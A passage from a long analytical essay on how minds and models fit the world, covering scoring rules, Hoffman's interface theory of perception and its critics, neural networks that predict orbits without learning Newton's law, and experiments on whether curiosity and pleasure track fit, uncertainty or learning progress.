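The forecaster who says 25% does better on the logarithmic score, and the one who says 1% does better on the Brier score. The 1% forecast is closer to the truth in percentage points, but it makes each rainy day very surprising, at 6.6 bits.

Which forecaster a person should trust depends on how much worse it is to get wet than to carry an umbrella. Suppose carrying an umbrella counts as a loss of 1 and getting wet as a loss of 20. A person who believes the 25% forecast will carry the umbrella every day and lose 1 a day, while a person who believes the 1% forecast will leave it at home and lose an average of 2 a day. If getting wet is a loss of only 5, the first person still loses 1 a day, but the second loses an average of just 0.5. Each proper score amounts to an average over decisions like this one. The Brier score weights them all equally,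 while the logarithmic score gives extra weight to those that depend on telling small probabilities from tiny ones, or large ones from near-certainty.

The logarithmic score adds up over a series of observations, it equals the length of an ideal code, and when there are three or more outcomes it is essentially the only proper score that depends only on the probability given to what happened. These are good reasons for an engineer to use it, but they don't show that it measures what a mind means by being close to the truth. Since no mind has perfect models, the choice of score affects which of its models count as better.

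William James wrote in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that "Believe truth!" and "Shun error!" are two different commands. A person can't follow both to the limit, because avoiding every error would require believing nothing, while missing no truths would require believing everything. Suppose a true belief is worth 1, a false one is worth $-c$, and having no belief is worth 0. Believing something then has positive expected value only if its probability is above $c/(1+c)$, which is 50% when $c$ is 1 and 90% when $c$ is 9. Two people who both give a rumour a probability of 80% may therefore disagree about whether to believe it, even if neither has misread the evidence. James thought that how we weigh the two aims reflects our temperament, and he objected to W. K. Clifford's demand that we put avoiding error first.

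### Does natural selection favour true perceptions?

Many scientists who study perception assume that evolution has made it accurate, because animals that saw the world more accurately left more descendants. Donald Hoffman, Chetan Prakash and their colleagues argue that evolution instead favours useful perceptions, which are very unlikely to be true.

Their first argument compares two strategies for choosing between things an animal can sense but not identify for certain. The "truth" strategy works out the most probable cause of each sensation and picks the sensation whose probable cause is most beneficial. The "fitness-only" strategy works out the average benefit of each sensation over all its possible causes and picks the highest. Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods and two signals. The richest food makes up a seventh of the supply, and each of the others makes up three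 sevenths. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

| Food | Benefit | Probability after signal A | Probability after signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 20 | 8% | 20% |
| Medium | 4 | 69% | 20% |
| Poor | 3 | 23% | 60% |

Signal A most probably comes from the medium food and signal B from the poor one, so the truth strategy picks A and earns an average of 5. The fitness-only strategy picks B and earns an average of 6.6, because B comes from the rich food more often than A does. A theorem extends this result to an animal with $n$ possible sensations, where the benefits and prior probabilities can take any values. The fitness-only strategy then drives out the truth strategy with probability at least $(n-3)/(n-1)$. This bound is a third for four sensations and 98% for a hundred.

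But the winning strategy needs accurate probabilities for the possible states of the world. It does better because it uses all of them, while the "truth" strategy uses only the single most probable state. A decision theorist would say that the "truth" animal has true enough beliefs but acts on them poorly. Prakash and colleagues use this framework to compare the two strategies, and then reject it. They think perception involves inferring states of the animal's own representations, not states of the world. The theorem doesn't establish that, since neither strategy works that way.

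The claim that the result becomes almost certain as the number of sensations grows also assumes that benefits can be arbitrary. The proof treats the sensations that the two strategies favour as unrelated. In nature, benefits usually change gradually, so slightly saltier water is slightly better or worse for a fish. An animal with more sensations can tell finer differences in saltiness, so the conditions behind each sensation are more alike, and the benefit of the most probable condition is closer to the average. The two strategies then bring nearly the same benefit.

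### Scrambled orders

The other argument is about structure. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) count a perception as true to the world if it preserves some of the world's structure, such as the order from less to more. They imagine a creature that sees only light grey and dark grey, and feeds on a substance they call stuph. If more stuph is always better, the fittest creature sees light grey where there is a lot and dark grey where there is little, which preserves the order. But if a medium amount is best, the fittest creature sees light grey for medium amounts and dark grey for both extremes, so it can't distinguish too little from too much.

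Many real benefits have this shape. For example, air with less than 19.5% or more than 23.5% oxygen is harmful to people. Prakash, Fields and colleagues prove that as the numbers of possible states and levels of benefit grow, the share of benefit functions that preserve order falls to zero. With three amounts and three levels of benefit, there are 27 functions, and in 10 of them a larger amount never brings less benefit. With ten of each, only about one function in 108,000 has that property. They prove similar results for three other structures, including the one shared by rotations of an object.

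Hoffman concludes that perceptions resemble the icons on a computer's desktop. A blue rectangular icon lets people use a file, even though nothing inside the computer is blue or rectangular. *Objects of consciousness* sets out this view, on which something in the world makes us see a lion but almost certainly doesn't resemble one. The same paper reports the obvious objection that if a tiger is charging at you, seeing the truth improves your fitness.

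The count gives equal weight to every possible function, however jagged, but nobody supposes that evolution assigns benefits at random. The oxygen curve fails to preserve order, but it has one smooth peak, so an animal that sensed only how good the air was would still learn a good deal about the oxygen level. As the psychologist Barton Anderson pointed out in 2015, however, the animal would know that something was wrong but not whether it needed more oxygen or less. Any creature that can act to restore a balance needs to know whether it has too much or too little, so even a single need whose benefit peaks at a middle level can favour a perception that preserves order.

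### Many needs, one pair of eyes

In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) reply that animals use the same senses for many purposes. They imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in brackish water, and whose best food, fly larvae, lives mostly in fresh water. We can simplify the frog's pools to three:

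| Pool | Good for eggs | Good for food |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0 | 1 |
| Brackish | 1 | 0 |
| Salty | 0 | 0 |

A frog that only laid eggs could see fresh and salty pools as the same, and one that only ate could see brackish and salty pools as the same. A frog that does both has to tell fresh, brackish and salty pools apart.

Berke and colleagues tested this with simulated evolution. The artificial animals began with random ways of perceiving resources and foraged for payoffs. The more successful ones were more likely to reproduce, with some mixing and mutation. Earlier simulations by Hoffman's group had used one kind of payoff, and perceptions tuned to that payoff took over. Berke and colleagues found that as the number of independent goals rose, the difference between useful and accurate perception disappeared. Hoffman and Manish Singh had considered the case of several goals in 2012,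 but saw no principled reason why it should make perception more accurate.

The reply assumes that perception can't be retuned for each goal. Berke and colleagues point out that a stick looks much the same whether you want to burn it or fight with it. If a frog's eyes could change with its needs, it could see only whether a pool was good for eggs when it needed to lay them, and only whether the pool had food when it was hungry. Hoffman's argument would then apply to each need separately. Defenders of Hoffman could also say that perception tracks a pool's average benefit over all purposes, but knowing that average wouldn't help a hungry frog.

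Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, turns the idea into a theorem. The importance of the difference between two states of the world, $w_1$ and $w_2$, is the average squared difference between their benefits $f$ over all the tasks an animal faces:

$$\sigma^2(w_1,w_2)=\big\langle (f(w_1)-f(w_2))^2\big\rangle_f$$

If this average is above zero, the best fixed perception gives the two states different sensations, provided there are enough sensations available. If it is zero, the animal can treat the states as the same without doing any worse. For the frog, fresh and salty pools differ by 0 as places for eggs and by 1 as places for food, so with equal weights the average is 0.5 and the frog should distinguish them. Hoffman's result is the case with only one task. When sensations are scarce, the best perception keeps the distinctions that matter most. A hawk, for example, may see small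 movements in fine detail and the texture of still objects poorly.

*Evolutionary Dynamics and Accurate Perception* reaches a similar conclusion about changing environments. Information that looks useless now can raise fitness later, at least up to a point. If two organisms use the same number of bits, the one that uses them to track reality generally has the advantage when the environment changes.

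These replies defend a limited kind of correspondence. The theorem concerns which states an animal distinguishes, and the frog does equally well whether salty water tastes the way it does to us or looks purple. Hoffman may therefore be right that the lion we see looks nothing like its cause. But a map can be accurate without resembling a landscape, and a model needs that kind of accuracy to predict. The replies also allow for errors wherever they do little harm, as may be true of errors about distant galaxies or the inside of an atom.

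### Networks trained to predict

Perlovsky's argument for the knowledge instinct draws on learning algorithms, but an algorithm trained to maximise likelihood can predict well without learning the law behind the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict the next position of planets in ten million simulated sequences. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is an exact match. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. In Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and the distance between them. The network's answers implied a different, nonsensical formula for each of five sets of solar systems, and three of the formulas didn't include distance at all. A comparison model that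 received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time. Networks trained on the board game Othello behaved much like the frog. The boards they reconstructed often had pieces wrong but still gave the right legal moves, which were all the networks had needed to predict. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) show that such networks can learn the missing law. They replaced the 7,000 separate bins for each coordinate with continuous numbers and added noise during training, and the network learned to fit ellipses to the planets' paths, as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it could no longer continue a long curve and learned to represent forces instead, so restricting the candidate models brought it closer to Newton's law than good prediction had.

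Predicting a wide range of human writing requires many more distinctions than predicting orbits, and the link between fit and ability looks stronger for writing. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in prediction is key to understanding the advances in AI. He published the log-perplexity, or average surprise, of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code that was kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this figure has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But prediction is only part of ability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared models that anyone can download. Among those whose underlying networks predicted equally well, scores on an index of capabilities still rose 52% as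 fast as the scores of the best downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If better prediction contributed nothing to ability, we would expect about 100%. Critics of perplexity as a yardstick attribute the rise mainly to training after the prediction stage. The comparison doesn't show whether models that predict better also have a more accurate picture of what the text is about, and the planetary example shows that a network can predict very well without one.

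## Does curiosity follow misfit, uncertainty or the rate of learning?

A diner who gives up on a good restaurant after one bad meal keeps a false model of it because they never go back. So what people learn depends on what makes them look again, and the theories so far differ on what that is.

### Four games

Suppose a person can practise four guessing games, each with two possible answers. They have mastered one game and partly learned the rules of two others, one easy and one hard. In the fourth game, the answers are random. The table gives the person's average surprise per guess, in bits.

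| Game | Ten guesses ago | Now | When fully learned | Who would choose it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0 | 0 | 0 | Someone maximising likelihood |
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | Someone following learning progress |
| Hard | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | Someone maximising information gain |
| Random | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Someone following prediction error |

The mastered game has the least surprise and the random game the most. Learning progress is greatest in the easy game, where surprise has just fallen by 0.5 bits. Expected information gain is the mutual information between the next answer and the rule. If the person's forecasts are well calibrated, it equals their present surprise minus the surprise that would remain if they knew the rule. Expected information gain is 0.9 bits for the hard game, 0.4 for the easy one and 0 for the random one.

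The order of choices differs too. Someone following progress finishes the easy game and then moves to the hard one. Someone maximising information gain starts with the hard game and switches to the easy one once there is less left to learn in the hard one. Someone following prediction error never leaves the random game. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* gives the similar example of an infant who can't stop watching the pattern of raindrops.

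Information gain is zero for the random game only if the person knows that it is random. If they suspect a hidden rule, they will expect to learn something by playing on, which complicates the experiments.

### Choosing with and without a test

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that offered people almost exactly this choice. Its 382 online participants guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked. The monsters came in four families. In the easiest, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food. In the next, they also differed in a feature that had no effect on the food. In the third, the hardest with a rule, the food depended on two features together. In the last, the food was random. After 15 compulsory guesses on each family, participants made 250 more on whichever families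 they chose. The researchers told 196 participants to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test, and gave the other 186 no goal.

| Family | Share of guesses, test expected (%) | Share of guesses, no test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6 | 33.0 |
| One feature and a distraction | 19.3 | 21.4 |
| Two features together | 23.2 | 22.2 |
| Random | 36.9 | 23.4 |

People who were trying to learn spent the most time on the random family, where there was nothing to learn. This seems to reflect prediction error, but they may have been looking for a rule, since nobody had told them that the family was random and the instructions said that a monster's appearance might predict its food. Without a test, people spread their guesses more evenly and slightly preferred the easiest family.

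To find out what guided individual choices, the researchers gave each family $i$ a utility at each moment $t$:

$$U_{i,t}=w_{PC}\,PC_{i,t}+w_{LP}\,LP_{i,t}$$

$PC$ is the proportion of correct guesses in the last 15 on that family, and $LP$ is the difference between the proportions correct in the earlier and later parts of those 15. The higher a family's utility, the more likely the person is to choose it. On Akaike's criterion, where lower is better, this model scored 492 on average and random choice scored 693. This means the model gave a typical choice a probability of about 0.38, compared with 0.25 for chance. It also scored better than models with only one of the two terms for 71% of the people who expected a test and 74% of the others.

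Progress therefore helps predict what people choose, but this doesn't show that most people seek it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was only 0.06 with a test and 0.08 without, and the standard deviation was above 0.6 in both groups. Many people must have had negative weights, meaning they moved away from families where their scores were changing. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* warns that group averages can hide such differences between people.

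The measure of progress is also noisy. Because it ignores the direction of the change, luck alone gives the random family an average "progress" of about 14 percentage points, while steady improvement from 50% to 100% correct over 15 guesses would give about 20. A person who relied on this signal would have trouble telling learning from chance.

Expecting a test changed the weight on success from 0.26 to −0.23 but hardly changed the weight on progress. It also helped people learn, even though they lost time on the random family. Of those who expected a test, 45% mastered all three families with rules, compared with 28% of the others. Among people whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought out low scores. However, people make progress only where they are learning, so quick learners would be more likely to look as if they were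 following progress.

Other experiments support a role for both learning progress and novelty. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people move between environments with noisy but learnable sequences of events. People stayed longer where they were making more progress, and chose the next environment partly for the progress they expected and partly for its novelty. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found the same two influences in 102 children who guessed where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game.

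### What infants look at

Infants can't rate their curiosity, but researchers can record when they look away. In one of the experiments in *The Goldilocks Effect* (Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, 2012), 42 infants aged seven and eight months watched a screen rise and fall in front of a place where a toy might be. The toy always appeared the first time. After that, it appeared with a probability that was fixed within each sequence but differed between sequences. Each sequence ended when the infant looked away for a full second.

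The researchers calculated how surprising each event would be to an ideal learner that initially considered "toy" and "no toy" equally likely. After the toy has appeared four times in a row, such a learner gives it a probability of 5/6, so another appearance has a surprise of 0.26 bits and an empty space has a surprise of 2.58 bits. Infants were least likely to look away when an event's surprise was about 1.25 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 42%. They looked away more often from events that were more predictable or more surprising than this.

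This effect was small and only just statistically significant. An event one standard deviation from the average surprise raised the chance of looking away by about 5%. In a second experiment, 30 infants watched toys pop up from three boxes. There, the same deviation raised the chance of looking away by 43% when the ideal learner predicted each event from the one before.

A drive for likelihood should make infants look away more as surprise rises, and a drive for prediction error should make them look away less. The U-shaped curve fits neither. It is tempting to conclude that infants want a moderate amount of surprise, but information gain can produce much the same curve. *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* measures what an event teaches as the KL divergence of the new forecast from the old. Applied to the toy behind the screen, this gives:

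| Seen so far | Next event | Surprise (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy 9 times | Toy | 0.14 | 0.0005 |
| Toy once | No toy | 1.58 | 0.085 |
| Toy 9 times | No toy | 3.46 | 0.041 |
| Toy 20 times | No toy | 4.46 | 0.023 |

Only a learner who has already seen a lot can find an event extremely surprising, and by then one exception hardly changes what the learner predicts. An infant who wanted information would therefore also be most interested in moderately surprising events.

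Poli, Serino and colleagues, in *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*, used an ideal learner to model how quickly infants looked at a stimulus, how long they looked, and how long they stayed with a sequence. The surprise of the event, the predictability of the sequence and the infant's progress in learning the sequence all helped to explain this behaviour, and none of the four formulas alone allows for all three.

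### Half-known answers

Kang, Hsu and colleagues, in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, had 19 students read 40 trivia questions and rate both their curiosity and their confidence $P$ that they knew the answer. Curiosity was highest at middling confidence. In units of each student's standard deviation, the best-fitting curve was

$$\text{curiosity}=-0.49-0.39P+4.77P(1-P)$$

which gives −0.49 for students with no idea, 0.51 for those who were 50% sure, and −0.88 for those who were certain. The correlation between curiosity and $P(1-P)$ was 0.44, so this kind of uncertainty accounted for about a fifth of the variation. The ratings were not just talk. In another experiment, 30 students had to spend scarce tokens or waiting time to see an answer, and they spent more when they were more curious. Those who paid in time waited an extra 3.7 seconds for each standard deviation of curiosity.

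Information gain doesn't predict this peak. Suppose one question has 16 answers that seem equally likely, and another has two. A student's best guess has a 6% chance of being right on the first question and a 50% chance on the second. But learning the answer would remove 4 bits of uncertainty from the first and only 1 from the second, so a student who wanted information would be more curious about the first, where they had no idea. $P(1-P)$ measures uncertainty about whether one's guess is right, not uncertainty about the answer. Learning progress is hard to apply here, because nobody has a record of improvement on a question they have just read.

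### When uncertainty puts people off

In a newer experiment, curiosity followed uncertainty more closely than information gain. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy (2026) asked 194 people to explore four tables, each with two decks of cards in two colours. Participants had to learn which deck on each table had more cards of a given colour. On every turn, they chose between two of the tables and turned over one card. They earned nothing until a test at the end of the round, which came at an unpredictable time.

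The researchers compared three rules for choosing a table: the one where the next card should reduce uncertainty most (expected information gain), the one the person is most uncertain about, or the one they have seen least of. Current uncertainty predicted choices best. It is also easier to judge than expected information gain, which requires a person to imagine each possible next card and what they would conclude from it. The novelty rule failed, since people tended to choose tables they had already seen more of. Simulations showed that this happens because tables with similar decks stay uncertain for longer, so people who follow uncertainty keep returning to them.

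But on about 22% of turns, the preference reversed. When people knew almost nothing about either table, with a combined uncertainty above about 1.85 of a possible 2 bits, they chose the one they knew better. These choices were faster and did not impair learning. Abir and colleagues suggest that people were saving mental effort.

*More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) reports that expected effort doesn't affect how curious people are. The two findings are compatible if effort changes what people do about their curiosity but not how curious they are. Most of the evidence here consists of choices, which would then be an unreliable measure of curiosity.

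### Novelty in one world, familiarity in another

Children play longer with new toys than with familiar ones, yet students are most curious about questions they can half answer. Dubey and Griffiths (2017), in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, proposed that both patterns are sensible in the right environment, and they developed the idea in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*. They start from the value of what a person knows:

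$$V=\sum_k p_k c_k,\qquad c_k=1-e^{-\gamma_k h_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of meeting thing $k$ in future, $c_k$ is the probability of responding to it correctly, $h_k$ is the number of past encounters with it, and $\gamma_k$ is how fast the person learns about it. $V$ is then the chance of getting the next encounter right. Curiosity about $k$ is the rate at which $V$ would rise with further exposure:

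$$\Omega_k=\frac{dV}{dh_k}=p_k\,\gamma_k\,e^{-\gamma_k h_k}$$

If everything is equally likely to turn up again, $p_k$ is constant and curiosity is greatest for what is new. If things turn up in proportion to how often they have done so before, $p_k$ grows with $h_k$, and curiosity peaks in between. With $\gamma_k$ set to 1, and in arbitrary units:

| Past encounters | Confidence | Curiosity, everything equally likely | Curiosity, future like the past |
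|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

In Dubey and Griffiths's example, someone in San Francisco is normally more curious about the local weather than the weather in Kakamega, but a job offer in Kakamega would change that.

The second curve peaks at a confidence of 63%, whereas Kang's students were most curious at about 46%. This is a minor problem, because the position of the peak depends on the assumed learning curve. The claim that the qualitative predictions hold for any rising learning curve is a more serious problem. If people learn little from their first few encounters and a lot from the next few, an extra encounter helps most in the middle, even when everything is equally likely to return. Lisa Son and Rajiv Sethi had already shown in 2006 that such S-shaped learning favours material of medium difficulty.

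To test the theory, Dubey and Griffiths gave Kang's 40 questions to 303 people online and analysed the answers of 253. Participants rated their curiosity and confidence, could then reveal any answer by waiting ten seconds, and finally tried to answer ten of the questions for eight cents each. Before revealing any answers, one group learned that the final quiz would favour questions they felt confident about, and the other learned that it would draw questions at random. The first group revealed answers most often when they were moderately confident, about 14 percentage points more often than when they had no idea. The second group revealed fewer answers the more confident they were.

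The theory predicts this, but people who only wanted to earn money would show the same pattern. With a random quiz, each question has a one-in-four chance of coming up, so revealing its answer is worth 2 cents to someone with no idea, 1 cent to someone who is 50% sure, and nothing to someone who is certain. If the quiz favours confident answers in proportion to the confidence $c$, the value is proportional to $c(1-c)$, which peaks at 50%. Dubey and Griffiths deliberately don't distinguish curiosity from other reasons for seeking information. For readers who do, the first ratings are better evidence, because people gave them before they knew the quiz rules. Curiosity peaked at middling confidence in both groups, as the theory predicts if people assume that the future will be like the past.

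Their other experiment varied difficulty. It gave 209 people three games in which they had to discover sequences of one, three or six key presses. After a brief trial of each game, they had 30 guesses to practise as they liked, before a bonus round with one of the games. These are the average numbers of guesses they spent on each:

| Condition | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trial | 6.7 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
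| Longer trial | 4.2 | 12.5 | 13.3 |
| Short trial, hard game 80% likely in the bonus round | 4.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

In all three conditions people began with the easy game and moved on to harder ones, as they would if they were following learning progress. But as with the monsters, expecting a test changed what people chose to learn. Learning progress alone doesn't explain why someone would practise the hard game more just because it is likely to come up.

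### One formula, a level up

If Dubey and Griffiths are right, no fixed target such as novelty, uncertainty or progress defines curiosity, but a single quantity underlies them all. Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025) generalise this in *The Curious U*. They review seven theories of why curiosity peaks at intermediate knowledge, and argue that in all of them learners end up maximising knowledge by pursuing progress, with the peak as a by-product. This goal is explicit in three of the theories. The other four describe feelings, such as a sense of conflict or of a gap in one's knowledge, that could lead people to do the same without any calculation.

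However, the theories don't all maximise the same thing. One of the three, by Manuel Lopes and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, defines the goal as

$$G=-\int \delta\big(f^*(x),\hat f(x)\big)\,dx$$

where $f^*(x)$ is what really happens in situation $x$, $\hat f(x)$ is what the learner's model predicts, and $\delta$ is the distance between them. $G$ measures correspondence over every possible situation, and gives them all equal weight. A learner who maximised it would care about the number of grains in a handful of sand. $V$ avoids this by weighting each thing by the chance of meeting it, but then a creature that can influence what it meets has an easy way to raise $V$. It can arrange to meet only what it already knows, and we are back in the dark room. Dubey and Griffiths escape this because in their model the environment sets the probabilities.

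$V$ also treats all correct responses as equally valuable. Dubey and Griffiths say, correctly, that the theory extends easily to rewards of different sizes, but the quantity to maximise is then expected reward, and fit matters only as a means to it. A single formula can still describe what curiosity is good for, but it no longer measures fit.

A formula this general also needs independent estimates of its terms. The participants in Ten's study who expected a test spent over a third of their guesses on the random family, where $\gamma$ is zero, and the theory can explain this only by assuming that they overestimated $\gamma$. Dubey and Griffiths similarly explain the appeal of British detective series by suggesting that good acting makes it seem important to know who the murderer is, as it would be if someone we knew had been killed. That may be true, but almost any interest looks rational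 if we can choose $p$ afterwards. A better test would be to ask viewers beforehand how likely they are ever to need to identify a murderer, then see whether their answers predict how many episodes they watch.

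## Does pleasure follow good fit or improving fit?

Perlovsky's account of the knowledge instinct ties pleasure both to how well a model fits and to how fast the fit is improving, and these ideas conflict. Viewers of a detective series, for example, find out who the murderer is in the last few minutes of an episode. If their pleasure depended on how well their model fitted the story, they would enjoy the solution for as long as they remembered it, but if it depended on how fast the fit was improving, the pleasure would come with the solution and then fade.

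### Chills at the top of the curve

Perlovsky defines an aesthetic emotion as a change in the similarity $L$, so pleasure depends on how fast $L$ changes. His collaborator Félix Schoeller studies aesthetic chills, the pleasant shivers people get from music, stories or ideas. In *Knowledge, curiosity, and aesthetic chills* (2015), Schoeller proposes that these chills occur when $L$ reaches its maximum and its derivative approaches zero, because the person then fully understands what is happening and what will follow. He expects the chills of horror at the opposite extreme, where anything could happen. But $L$ has stopped changing at both points, so by Perlovsky's definition the person should feel no aesthetic emotion at either.

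In the earlier example with four signals, log $L$ rose by 2.4 and 2.9 in the last two steps. Schoeller's hypothesis places the chills on the plateau that follows. A high log $L$ can't be the trigger, because people don't keep shivering for as long as they understand something. A slope of zero can't be the trigger either, since someone who has sat in a dark room for an hour has also reached a plateau.

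The two claims are compatible if feelings outlast the changes that cause them. Suppose the pleasure at each step equals the latest rise in log $L$ plus half the pleasure at the previous step. Pleasure is then 2.8 at the fifth step, 4.3 at the sixth, and 2.1 at the seventh, when $L$ is no longer rising. It is strongest when $L$ reaches its maximum, as Schoeller expects, even though only changes in $L$ produce it.

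This repair has a testable consequence. If the same total rise were spread over sixty equal steps, the pleasure would never exceed about 0.2. So someone might get a chill from understanding a thing in a moment, but not from reaching the same understanding slowly. If only the level of fit mattered, the pleasure would end up the same either way.

### Speed compared with expectation

Drawing on their work on goals, Charles Carver and Michael Scheier proposed in 1990 that one process in the mind compares where a person is with where they want to be, and a second monitors how fast the gap is closing. In their theory, the second process produces feelings, which are good when the gap closes faster than some reference rate and bad when it closes more slowly. A beginner who is improving faster than expected can therefore feel better than an expert who is improving only as fast as expected.

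In 2002 John Lawrence, Carver and Scheier tested this by giving people invented scores on an ambiguous task. Everyone scored 50% on the last of six blocks, but some had risen to that score, some had fallen to it, and others had stayed there throughout. Compared with the steady group, mood improved among those whose scores had risen and worsened among those whose scores had fallen. The final score can't explain this difference, because it was the same for everyone. The scores represented success at a task, not the fit of a model, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the pleasure of understanding. But experiments on aesthetic pleasure need the same design, with the final level held fixed and the route to it varied.

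Carver and Scheier's reference rate also distinguishes their theory from Perlovsky's, in which any rise in $L$ is pleasant. A student who understands a little more of a textbook each evening, but much less than the exam requires, may well be miserable despite this progress. Carver and Scheier's theory allows for this, as does the version of the free-energy account that compares progress with expectation.

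### The pleasure of an answer

Perlovsky and colleagues gave 32 people ten questions each, such as what "anamorphosis" means and how critics rank restaurants. Participants marked on a line how curious they were about each answer, then read it and marked how pleasant it was to learn. Across the 320 pairs of ratings, curiosity and pleasure had a correlation of 0.61, so each accounted for 37% of the variation in the other. The average correlation within individuals was 0.59, so the result isn't just due to some people giving high marks to everything.

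In a later article, Perlovsky calls this study an experimental proof that emotions specific to knowledge exist. The study is reasonable evidence that people enjoy getting an answer they wanted. But each participant gave both ratings within a few minutes, and somebody who likes eating out would probably be curious about restaurant rankings and also enjoy reading about them. Nobody measured how well the participants' models fitted before or after the answer, so the correlation can't show that a change in fit caused the pleasure.

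Another part of the study, which Perlovsky and colleagues used only as a control, bears more directly on whether pleasure follows the level of fit or its rate of improvement. The same people read ten other pieces of information, said whether they had already known each one, and rated how pleasant it was to read. Within individuals, the correlation between already knowing something and enjoying it averaged −0.30. The researchers counted only correlations above 0.53 as significant, but that threshold suits a single correlation across 32 people. If prior knowledge and pleasure were unrelated, an average of 32 correlations from ten items each would typically differ from zero by only about 0.06, so −0.30 is unlikely to be chance.

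A fact that people already know fits their model very well. If pleasure followed the level of fit, people should have enjoyed the known facts at least as much as the new ones, but they enjoyed them less. This favours the view that pleasure follows improving fit, unless the known facts were duller (one item was how to bake bread).

### Three sentences and a film

Schoeller and Perlovsky tried to produce and prevent chills in 30 students at the University of Copenhagen. Each student spent 90 seconds considering a sentence, then watched a one-minute film of a dance set to the slow movement of a Mozart piano concerto. Ten students got Pascal's remark that the highest function of reason is to show people that some things lie beyond it. Ten got "I once saw an apple in a tree", and ten got Noam Chomsky's "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but makes no sense. The researchers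 expected Pascal's sentence to engage the broadest models in the mind and prepare them for the film, and Chomsky's to do the opposite.

Four students in the Pascal group had chills, three in the apple group and none in the Chomsky group. Schoeller and Perlovsky report that the difference between the Pascal and Chomsky groups is significant, with a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the sentences made no difference. It is 0.043 if we count only differences in the predicted direction, but 0.087 if we count differences in both directions. A test of all three groups together gives a p-value of 0.15.

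The ratings of pleasure have a similar problem. On a scale from 0 to 10, the Pascal group averaged 7.2 and the Chomsky group 5.7, but the p-value for the overall difference between the three groups was 0.058. The researchers then compared the groups in pairs and reported a p-value of 0.032 for Pascal against Chomsky, after what they described as a Bonferroni correction. This correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, because making more comparisons increases the chance of a lucky result. But 0.032 is the uncorrected value calculated from their figures, and the corrected value is 0.097.

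Groups of ten are too small to support Schoeller and Perlovsky's conclusion that their results demonstrate a strong dependence of aesthetic experience on meaning. There is no sign that Pascal's sentence encouraged chills more than the apple did, and Chomsky's may have discouraged them by annoying people. Schoeller, Eskinazi and Garreau (2018), in *Dynamics of the knowledge instinct*, report a replication in a different cultural setting, where incoherence again inhibited chills and pleasure again rose with meaning. The replication makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't help determine whether pleasure follows good fit or improving fit, because the method doesn't track how fit changes during the film.

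The Copenhagen team also asked 60 students to describe a scene that had given them chills, and could use 23 of the descriptions. More than 80% of these scenes had music and came from the last third of a film, and 58% revealed something crucial to the plot. Schoeller and Perlovsky think chills come when the conflict is resolved and viewers no longer need to predict anything. But directors also put reunions, sacrifices and the best music in the last act. One student chose the scene in *Titanic* in which a mother tells her children a bedtime story as the ship goes down. Viewers knew beforehand that the ship would sink, so it is hard to see what improved in their model at that moment, and pity seems a simpler explanation for the chills.

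### Surprise in melodies and chords

Music allows better tests, because a computer model can estimate what listeners expect from one note to the next. Gold, Pearce and colleagues, in *Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music*, trained such a model on 903 folk songs and chorale melodies. They then used it to calculate the average surprise of 55 real melodies, each about half a minute long, and how uncertain a listener would be before each note. In their first study, 43 people rated how much they liked each melody. The best-fitting curve was

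$$\text{liking}=\text{constant}-0.21z-0.09z^2$$

where $z$ is the melody's average surprise, in standard deviations above or below the mean for the whole set.

If liking followed present fit, it would fall steadily as surprise rose, and over most of the range it did. Liking peaked at $z=-1.17$, so people preferred melodies that were quite predictable, though not the most predictable ones. The curve fitted the ratings only slightly better than a straight line, explaining 26.3% of the variation rather than 25.3%. In a second study, with 27 people and 12 of the melodies, the bend was clearer and the peak came at medium surprise.

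The second group heard all 12 melodies seven times, and their liking declined from the first hearing to the last. Each hearing should make a melody more predictable, so the decline counts against the idea that pleasure follows good fit. We would expect the decline if people enjoy learning, because each hearing leaves less to learn, though hearing anything seven times in an hour may be tedious for other reasons. However, if the pleasure came from learning, listeners should also have preferred more surprise as they got to know the melodies, and Gold and colleagues found no such shift.

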